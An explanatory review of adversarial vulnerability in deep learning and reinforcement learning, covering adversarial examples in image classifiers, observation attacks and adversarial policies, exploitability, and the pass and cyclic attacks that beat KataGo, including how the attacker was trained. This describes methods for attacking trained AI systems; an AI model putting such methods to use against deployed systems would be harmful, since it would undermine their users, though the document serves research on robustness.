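# Adversarial vulnerability in reinforcement learning: is it a general property of deep learning?

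## What adversarial examples, adversarial opponents and exploitability are

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error, and it has produced programs that play the board game Go better than any human. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games, even though human amateurs beat that opponent.

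Image recognition networks fail in a similar way. Researchers have known since 2013 that a neural network can label almost every photograph correctly and still mislabel an altered copy that people can't tell from the original. The Go failure may be another case of this weakness, or it may have its own causes. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some terms from machine learning and a few from game theory.

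### Adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. If the input is a photograph, x is a long list of pixel brightnesses and the label might be "panda". The function is usually a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network returns the right labels for a large collection of examples.

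Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change d that made a network f assign that label to x + d, with x + d still a valid image. They found such a change for every network and image they tried, and it was usually hard to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

Later work mostly fixes the size of the change beforehand. Given a budget e, an adversarial example is an input x + d that meets three conditions:

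- no pixel changes by more than e;
- f(x + d) differs from f(x), where f(x) was correct;
- the true label of x + d is still the true label of x.

The last condition rules out changes such as painting a gibbon over a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for thinking that it holds when e is small. Digital images often store brightness in 8 bits, which discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's answer should not depend on a difference too small for the file to record. Their best-known example is a picture of a panda that a network relabels as a gibbon after a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the size of that smallest step. To find the change, they calculated whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the network's error, then moved every pixel by e in the direction that raised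 it. The change is d = e · sign(∇J), where ∇J is the gradient of the error J with respect to the image.

The direction of a change to an input matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. So a network can be very good on typical inputs, even badly damaged ones, and still lack worst-case robustness, meaning that it fails on the inputs that are worst for it.

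Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the field has no agreed definition of it. He preferred the broad definition that he and others had given in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Under this definition, the change need not be small. Goodfellow included a photograph he had taken on his phone of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The budget e is a convenience for researchers, because it lets them copy the label of a nearby image instead of asking a person about each new one. The narrower definition is still in use, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example by a small change to a natural input.

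The choice of definition matters for Go. Moving one stone can change which move is right, so no limit e on the size of the change guarantees that the right answer stays the same. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) remark in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that it is not obvious what robustness means for a Go program. The narrow definition would exclude the Go failure by stipulation, which would not help answer whether the vulnerability is general. The wider definition is therefore the useful one: an input altered or chosen so that a trained model errs on it, though the right answer is clear to a person or to a stronger judge.

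### Reinforcement learning, self-play and tree search

A classifier gives a single answer, whereas a reinforcement learning program, or agent, makes a series of choices, each of which affects the next. Murphy (2024) describes the standard setup in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey. At each step the agent is in some state (in Go, a board position) and picks an action (a move). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number. In Go the reward can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, given only at the end of the game.

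The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training tries to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole run. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 fifteen steps away counts as 0.86. The agent usually also learns a value estimate, which is a prediction of how much reward it will collect from the current state onward. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks compute the policy, the value estimate or both.

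An image classifier learns from a fixed collection of examples, while a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own by acting, so its experience depends on how it acts. If its play never leads to a certain kind of position, it gets no practice in such positions.

In a two-player game the agent needs an opponent, and it usually learns through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reached a superhuman level at chess this way with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. KataGo is trained in much the same way. Its network has a policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning.

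KataGo normally runs a tree search before it moves, rather than playing straight from the policy head. From the current position, the search follows promising moves through positions it has already examined until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the search adds it to the tree and uses the result to update its estimates for every move on the path that led there. The search then repeats from the current position. Go researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that their KataGo network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player with no search, and well above the best humans at 4,096 visits.

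Training also uses search. The policy head learns to imitate the moves the search chose, and the value head learns to predict the winner, so each round of self-play starts from a slightly better player. The method relies heavily on the network's judgment. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the conventional chess program it defeated, examined 70 million. If the value estimate is badly wrong for some kind of position, the search carries over the error unless it looks far enough ahead to reach positions where the error is clear.

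### Altering what the agent observes, or playing against it

The most direct way to apply adversarial examples to agents is an observation attack, which changes the agent's input but not its environment. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) did this with Atari games such as Pong, where a slight change to the screen image that the network receives makes it move the paddle the wrong way. Game frames have no labels for the correct move, so the researchers assumed that a well-trained policy's preferred action was correct and calculated the change to the image that would push the policy away from it.

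Errors of this kind can pile up. One wrong label does no harm to the next photograph, but one wrong move leaves the agent in a worse state, from which it must choose again while the attack continues. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this compounding as the main difference from supervised learning, the kind of training that classifiers get. (It also covers attacks on the environment's dynamics, where the attacker changes how the world responds to an action.)

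An observation attack requires access to the agent's input. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists among the standard assumptions that the attacker can access the observation channel or infer what passes through it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, thought that real attackers would seldom have such access. A pedestrian can change what a car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or remove a building from the image.

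They therefore let the attacker act in the same world as the agent. An adversarial policy, in their sense, is an opponent trained to make one particular agent fail, using only moves that the rules allow. The agent under attack is the victim, and its weights stay frozen while the attacker trains. Gleave and colleagues defend this as realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it. It also makes the attacker's job much easier. A frozen victim responds to each state by a fixed rule, so from the attacker's side it is just another part of the environment. The two-player game becomes a one-player problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can solve it, with reward for beating the victim. (The terminology is not uniform. Some papers on observation attacks also use "adversarial policy" for a network that generates the noise.)

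A strong enough Go player would also beat KataGo, but that would not count as an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore look for non-transitivity, a cycle of results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the opponent. This cycle is good evidence that the opponent wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by being good at Go.

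Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and gray-box in between. Goodfellow complained that authors use "black box" for quite different amounts of access, so it is safer to state what access the attacker has.

An attacker who has the weights can calculate the harmful direction directly, as Huang and colleagues did in their white-box experiments. An attacker who can see only the outputs has to send inputs and learn from what comes back. NIST reports that recent attacks on classifiers often need fewer than 1,000 such queries. An attacker with no access can build the attack against a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples fool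 a second network trained on entirely separate data, and Huang and colleagues later found that attacks also transfer between game-playing agents.

Adversarial opponents have generally been trained without access to the victim's weights. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the attacker observed only the victim's actions. In the Go experiments of Wang and colleagues and of Tseng and colleagues, the attacker could run the victim's network on any position but could not read its weights or compute gradients through it. Wang and colleagues also tested their opponent against Go programs it had never trained against, which is the no-access case. A successful attack is stronger evidence of vulnerability when the attacker knew little about the victim, and a failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the attacker knew everything about it.

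### Exploitability

Game theory has an exact measure of how badly a policy can lose. Take a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of the game is what a player can expect when both sides play perfectly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, compare this with what happens when one policy stays fixed and the other side plays the best possible reply to it:

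exploitability = best opponent's expected payoff − value of the game to that opponent

(Their formal version averages the figure over the two seats at the table.)

Rock-paper-scissors shows how it works. Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The value of the game is 0, since a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even against anyone. Now suppose that somebody plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always makes the same choice can expect, per game:

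- with paper: ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25
- with rock: ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0
- with scissors: ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −0.25

Mixing these choices only averages their payoffs, so always playing paper is the best reply. The rock-lover loses 0.25 a game against it, so its exploitability is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25.

Against an opponent who chooses at random, the rock-lover breaks even, so no number of such games would reveal the weakness. Constant paper beats the rock-lover but is a terrible strategy. It loses every game to constant scissors, so its exploitability is 1, four times the rock-lover's. The rock-lover in turn beats constant scissors by 0.25 a game, which completes a cycle like the one between KataGo, the amateurs and the opponent that Wang and colleagues trained. A bad player can therefore reliably beat a good one without any paradox, though it is surprising that this can still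 happen to KataGo after so much training.

Exploitability can't be computed exactly for Go, because finding an exact best reply requires searching the whole tree of possible games, and Timbers and colleagues put Go at roughly 10^170 decision points. The exact value would not be very informative anyway. They point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable, by this measure, as a program that always resigns. So they train an opponent against the fixed policy and ask how hard it is to learn to win.

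A trained opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might exist. Timbers and colleagues measured how close the bound comes in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Against a player who acts at random, their neural-network opponent recovered 86% of the exact value. An agent trained with A2C, a common reinforcement learning method, was slightly more exploitable than the random player by the exact measure (4.78 against 4.74, summed over both seats). The researchers had no reason to expect A2C to do well in a game with hidden cards, but the result shows that training alone can fail to lower exploitability.

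A successful attack sets a lower bound on exploitability, but a failed attack shows only that one attacker, on one budget, did not find a weakness. Wang and colleagues assume KataGo has weaknesses, since perfect Go is out of reach, so they report how much computing power the attack took alongside its win rate. Tseng and colleagues define a robust Go program as one that avoids game-losing blunders a human would not make, and that can be beaten only by opponents that take a great deal of computing power to train. More speculatively, they also want the program to be able to get out of trouble by searching more during play.

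### Three senses of "general"

The claim that adversarial vulnerability is a general property of deep learning may be about prevalence, meaning that every deep reinforcement learning agent has failures of this kind. Relevant evidence would include attacks on many agents across different games, training methods and types of network, with the attacker's resources stated each time. Summaries of the field tend to support the claim. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), for instance, describes the vulnerability as broad and persistent. But a list of published attacks probably overstates the case, since failed attacks are harder to publish. The most telling evidence would be an agent that withstood an attacker with ample resources. The claim also has to mean more than "no agent is perfect", because every imperfect policy loses something to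 its best opponent. It becomes interesting when the attack takes few resources and the mistake is one that a person would easily avoid.

A stronger claim is that the failures have a common cause. Their prevalence does not establish this, because a network that mislabels a slightly altered image of a panda and a Go program that misjudges a group of stones could be failing for unrelated reasons. The best evidence on this question comes from experiments that change one suspected cause and hold the rest fixed. In one such experiment, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design borrowed from image recognition, with a transformer. The new program still lost to the same kind of attack, which rules out the convolutional design as the explanation but leaves other possible causes, including self-play. Finding the same failure in agents that never trained by self-play would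 count against self-play as the explanation too.

The remaining sense is that the same defences help, or fail, everywhere. Goodfellow observed that if the attacker commits to an attack first, the defender can train on it and usually wins. Defence becomes extremely difficult when the attacker can adapt to it. Only adaptive attacks, developed after the defence is in place, show whether it works, so a fair comparison between image classifiers and Go has to use them in both domains. Even then, a defence that fails in both is weak evidence of a shared cause, because it can fail for different reasons in each. A defence that withstood adaptive attacks in one domain but failed in the other would be more informative, since it would suggest that the two problems have different causes.

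## How simple strategies beat superhuman Go programs

### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A lone stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones.

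A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe for good, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group that can neither enclose two such points nor escape is "dead". It may stay on the board for a long time, since the opponent can capture it whenever necessary.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores its stones plus the empty points that only its stones surround, and White gets a few extra points (usually 6.5 in the experiments below) for moving second. Before scoring, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them, but computer programs usually skip this step. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard rule set for computer Go. Under these rules, a stone left on the board counts as alive unless it is inside an area that the other side could hold even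 by passing every turn.

### How the attacker learns

The researchers trained the attacker's network with KataGo's own method, except that it plays a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learns only from positions where the attacker is to move, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

They also had to change the tree search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the searcher. That is a sensible assumption against an unknown opponent, but a wasteful one against an opponent whose habits the attacker can look up. So whenever the attacker's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it runs KataGo's network and draws a reply at random from the probabilities in the policy head. On its own turns the search follows the usual recipe and takes the move c with the highest score:

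score(c) = V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average value estimate over the positions examined so far beneath c, and p(c) is the probability that the attacker's policy head gives to c. N is the number of positions in this part of the tree, n(c) is the number of those beneath c, and α is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but the search has rarely tried.

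Suppose a move loses to one correct reply and wins against every other, and KataGo's policy head gives the correct reply a 2% chance. An ordinary search that finds the reply will reject the move, but the attacker's search will rate it about 98% likely to work. The attacker can therefore choose moves that win against KataGo but would be terrible against a competent opponent.

This search assumes that KataGo plays directly from its policy head, so it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo also searches. The researchers built a second version that runs KataGo's full search at each KataGo turn it simulates. This version is more accurate, but it multiplies the attacker's computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so they used it only in side experiments.

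The attacker's network starts from random weights, because copying KataGo's would have broken the assumption that the attacker can't read them. Starting from scratch also encourages training to find weaknesses rather than produce a slightly better Go player. The network is small, needing about 1/48 as much computation per position as KataGo's.

An attacker trained only against KataGo's strongest network would lose every game and have little to learn from, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, which let the attacker start against an early, weak one and move to a stronger one once it won more than half its games. After it reached the strongest network, the researchers gradually increased that network's search, eventually to 131,072 visits a move, and raised the win rate needed to advance to 75%.

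### The pass attack

The first attacker this process produced won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip). Training KataGo took at least 15,881, so the attacker needed at most 0.13% as much computation.

The attacker appears to play badly. It secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily capture them. KataGo surrounds almost everything else and then passes. The attacker passes too, which ends the game. The attacker's corner counts as its territory because there are no KataGo stones in it. KataGo's area is far larger, but the attacker's stones are scattered throughout it, so the empty points there count for neither player.

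In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The attacker's network estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%. So a neural network much smaller than KataGo's can evaluate these positions accurately.

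Some Go players thought that KataGo hadn't blundered. Two people finishing such a game would agree that the scattered stones were dead, and KataGo would win by a large margin. On this view, the attacker won on a technicality because KataGo passed, as a polite human player would.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo has optional features for playing by human conventions, but that they had turned these off. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and it trained on no other rule set more often. It therefore lost under rules it had trained on and the researchers had configured it to use.

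This answers the objection that the win was a technicality, but not completely. David Wu, who created KataGo, estimated that these exact rules made up only a few percent of the training games, or 10 to 20% if close variants count. The error was also narrow, because it concerned only when to stop playing. The attack weakened as soon as KataGo searched at all, and it no longer worked at 32 visits per move. Even a script that placed stones at random could exploit the error, winning every game against an earlier KataGo network that played without search.

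The researchers then wrote a patch that prevents KataGo from passing until the only moves left are inside territory it can't lose. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games played against it without search. It also beat the pass attacker in all 1,000 test games.

The patch created a new vulnerability. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so the right move is to pass, but the patched program often can't. One attacker that the researchers trained from an early KataGo network learned to set up these standoffs. It lost to the unpatched program.

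### The cyclic attack

Repeating the original training, this time against the patched program, produced the attack that made the work famous. An expert player on the team went through one typical game in detail.

The attacker's moves are poor from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board that any good player would call dead. Over many moves, KataGo surrounds the group with stones that link up into a ring. From move 74 the attacker slowly builds a wall outside the ring, trapping it between the wall and the small group. KataGo still has simple ways to save its stones, which a person who had played for only a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere. At move 189 the attacker closes the ring's last way out, and KataGo loses a game it had been winning by a huge margin.

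The ring needs space, and the attack won games only on boards of 12 lines or more. It also took a long time to emerge. Early in training, the attacker beat weak networks, but the expert could not find a plan behind those wins. By about 220 million training steps, the attacker was trapping large groups that were short of liberties, although KataGo could have captured the loose stones surrounding them. The final attacker was trained for 545 million steps. KataGo evidently had trouble with large surrounded groups in general, not only with rings, but the attacker won most reliably with rings.

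The results depend on how much KataGo searches, and some of them come from the patched program and some from the original:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| No search | original | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | original | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | original | 72% | 50 |

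The two bottom rows come from few games. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% figure is roughly 58% to 84%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for the 82% figure, so those rows alone don't prove that the extra search helped. But the attack still works against ten million visits, which nobody would use in practice because each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker used 600 visits throughout, and giving it more did not help.

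The attacker usually wins or loses by a wide margin. *Cyclic attack*, a page on the researchers' website, lists ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight of them, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it loses heavily if the trap fails.

Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which is about six years on one GPU and 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Most of that went to running KataGo's search during practice games, since the attacker played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had in its own training. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Both versions took far more compute than fooling an image classifier, which may need only a single gradient calculation.

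### How KataGo fails, and how far search helps

For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the attacker captures its ring of stones. In some games it swings wildly first. The attacker's estimates change much more slowly and are less extreme. KataGo's network seems to misjudge groups that loop back on themselves, which rarely occur in its normal play.

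KataGo plays elsewhere because it estimates that nothing is at stake, not because it is taking a risk. This mistake fits the broad definition of an adversarial example well, since even a beginner could find the right move.

More search should help, since a program that looked far enough ahead would foresee the capture. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at about 1,600 visits, each chosen as its last chance to win. KataGo picked a losing move in all ten at 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight at 500,000. This test isolates the effect of search on judgment better than win rates do, because a program that searches more may win more often by building fewer rings, without judging them any better.

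But the attacker also adapts to search. The expert compared 25 games that an older attacker had won against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 that the final attacker had won against it at ten million. KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 6.4 moves ahead of it in the first set and 8.4 in the second. The final attacker had trained against deeper search, and KataGo had to look further ahead to avoid its traps. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it examine a billion positions before choosing a move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

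KataGo's wins are also not always evidence that it detected the danger. The expert looked at ten games that the attacker lost, and in all of them the attacker had led KataGo to build a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four games, the attacker had a capture available at once or a move later but didn't take it, in some cases because it wrongly predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out, though usually with moves that a player comfortably ahead might have made anyway.

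### A novice beats the attacker

The cyclic attacker is a bad Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. He beat the pass attacker by more than 250 points with either colour, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The team also ran the cyclic attacker for a month on KGS, a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice rank.

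These games complete the non-transitive cycle, though the test favoured the humans in one respect, because the attacker's search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies. The researchers doubt that an accurate model of the human opponent would have changed the result, because their attackers often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo. This is an informed guess, but the large margins make it plausible.

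### Other programs, and people who learned the trick

A weakness found only in KataGo would be little more than a bug, so the researchers ran the cyclic attacker, without retraining, against two other programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, at settings they judged to be superhuman. The attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

These win rates are notable because a player this weak should win no games. The best human professionals almost never beat these programs, but the attacker occasionally did, even though it played at novice level and its search was predicting the moves of a different program. It still lost well over 90% of the games, so much of what it had learned must have been specific to KataGo. Attacks also transferred unevenly between versions of KataGo. The final attacker did well against a network from about a quarter of the way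 through KataGo's training but poorly against a much earlier one.

People turned out to carry the attack across much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played the strategy himself without a computer's help. His recipe has four parts:

1. Set up a small group and get the program to surround it, so that its stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring, loosely at first.
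3. Make the capture certain before the program reacts.
4. Keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and 14 of 15 against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. In the one game he lost to JBXKata005, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

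Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 "handicap" stones, extra stones that the weaker player in Go can place on the board before play begins. He gave the program three, then five, then nine, and won each time. A professional who received nine stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

Other people have since used the same approach against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. *Vision transformer*, a page on the same website, adds Golaxy to the list. Pelrine's results against Leela Zero were better than the trained attacker's 6.1%, although the settings differed. The attacker had learned moves fitted to KataGo's replies, whereas Pelrine had learned the idea behind them and could adjust it to each opponent. A trained attacker can therefore have a low transfer rate even when the programs largely share a weakness.

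The cyclic attack in Go is a strategy with a describable purpose, unlike the noise that makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon, which nobody can look at, understand and reproduce by hand. This difference doesn't settle whether the two attacks have a common cause, but it shows that the cyclic attack isn't a fragile pattern of stones that happens to work against one particular set of weights.

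### Ke Jie and Shin Jin-seo in 2026

In August 2026 Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like an idiot. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the stream, Ke explained that researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and people then found that they could do the same. He said that the human plays chaotic moves, the program follows passively, and its position slowly collapses, even if it started with nine extra stones. Ke added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug at the time.

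His account closely matches the work of Wang and colleagues, including the nine stones. It is weak evidence about current programs because it gives no games, program versions or settings, and readers cannot check the remark about AlphaGo. The article also claims that the weakness is essentially the same as adversarial examples in image recognition. This is the common-cause claim, and the only support the article offers for it is the observation that AI systems have blind spots.

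The win rates in the table above come from a KataGo network that predates December 2022, when KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training, so they are not estimates for the networks of 2025 or 2026.

A month before Ke's livestream, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo in a completely different way. They played a three-game match in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, had 20 seconds for each move and could not think during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours a game plus extra time.

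Shin lost the first game badly. KataGo's unexpected second move upset all his preparation, and the program then took advantage of a small mistake at move 90, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. He won the next game by 4.5 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he planned to choose an opening that would settle much of the board early and leave KataGo little room to catch up. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points, again by avoiding fights and holding territory, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

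Accounts differ on how much the two stones were worth. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *go lives*, calls them a slight advantage, roughly one extra move. The Chinese reports put the head start at 17 or 18 points, and 观察者网 gives Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the last game. Both can be right, because one extra move is a small advantage for a beginner but a very large one between players who waste almost nothing. Most observers still expected Shin to lose, because KataGo had crushed other professionals at the same handicap.

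Shin won by starting with a large lead and keeping most of it through careful play, which is not evidence of adversarial vulnerability. The result fits a transitive ranking, since Shin also beats the amateurs whom KataGo beats. It shows only that KataGo, on limited hardware, is less than two stones better than the best human on a good day. Pelrine, an amateur, gave a KataGo program a nine-stone handicap and won. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the programs and settings differed, but ordinary skill can't explain a gap of that size.

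The match coverage also suggests why the cyclic attack went unnoticed for so long. According to 羊城晚报, when a strong program leaves an unsettled group alone, human opponents stay away because they can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. In the cyclic attack, KataGo leaves its ring alone even though it has no answer.

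## The view that all neural networks share this weakness

On one view, KataGo's defeats were predictable, though they surprised many people because the program is so strong. Training rewards a neural network for doing well on average, so it does little to correct mistakes on inputs that almost never come up, and an attacker who looks for such inputs can find them easily. People who hold this view see the same failure wherever researchers have looked for it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) lists attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, question-answering systems and speech recognisers as well as image classifiers.

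Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit. It plays far better than any human, and because Go is a contest, a program that plays well on average should also hold up against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. They argued that if even KataGo has failures of this kind, a wide range of other systems probably does too.

Before the project had any results, Adam Gleave, one of its two lead researchers, found that about half of the people who spoke to him about it thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness. The other half thought that weaknesses obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one. Both groups were usually very confident, and Gleave later wished he had surveyed them.

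Gleave thought that weaknesses were likely, given how other machine learning systems fail. He didn't know how hard they would be to find, because an attacker had to beat KataGo's search as well as its network, and there was evidence that image classifiers become more robust with more training data. After the patch against the pass attack, the team considered cancelling the training run. They kept it going because they had idle GPUs, and a few days later the attacker's win rate rose sharply. The result convinced Gleave that scale improves robustness less than he had thought.

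There was no agreed theory that could have settled the argument beforehand. Researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial examples in image classifiers, and these lead to different predictions about a Go program.

### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues first guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets close to every ordinary image, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number. The pockets would be so small that a test set would almost never contain an adversarial example. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet, a well-known image network, could magnify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them across all eight layers gives nearly 800,000, though the real growth may be far smaller. The calculation also doesn't explain why one network's adversarial examples fool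 another.

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea of pockets. They argued that networks fail because they respond to their inputs in too simple a way, almost in proportion. Take a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker may shift each input by 0.01. If the attacker matches the direction of each shift to the sign of its weight, every shift raises the score by 0.001:

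- aligned shifts: 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10
- random shifts: √10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, as the typical size

Random shifts mostly cancel, so their total averages zero and is usually around 0.1 in either direction. The aligned shifts are no larger individually, but together they move the score a hundred times as far. If the model converts scores to probabilities in the standard way, a change from +5 to −5 takes its confidence in the right answer from 99.3% to 0.7%. With only 100 inputs, the aligned shifts would move the score by 0.1. The attack works because the model has so many inputs, which is also why random noise does so little harm to image classifiers.

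Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks are not linear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues found that as they increased the size of a change in a fixed direction, a network's scores moved in nearly straight lines. The wrong answers held over a wide range of sizes, which would not happen if they came only from small, isolated regions of possible inputs. A purely linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% wrong under attack, so depth is not necessary for the problem. Networks built from units that respond only near a particular point still made many mistakes under attack, but their average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Such networks are worse at handling ordinary variation between images.

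Two control experiments are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are random quirks. Training a network on randomly altered images barely helped, since the network still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial images. Combining twelve separately trained networks didn't help much either, because an attack on the whole group caused a 91% error rate.

The linear theory explains how an attack can succeed once a network has certain weights, but it explains less about why training produces those weights. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a hidden layer can, in principle, represent a function that resists attack, but standard training does not require the network to learn one.

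### Rare errors close to almost every input

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have an error near every input. They used a problem with a known answer, in which a network must decide which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. They are in 500-dimensional space, so each point is a list of 500 numbers.

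A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. The researchers then found errors by searching only points exactly on the sphere. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error they could find was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

They proved that any classifier with a given error rate on the inner sphere must have errors this close, however it works:

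average distance to nearest error ≤ roughly Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. At 99.9999% accuracy it is 4.75 / 22.4, or about 0.21. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles the limit, because in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Even if the errors are all packed into a cap around one pole, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, so it is close to most points.

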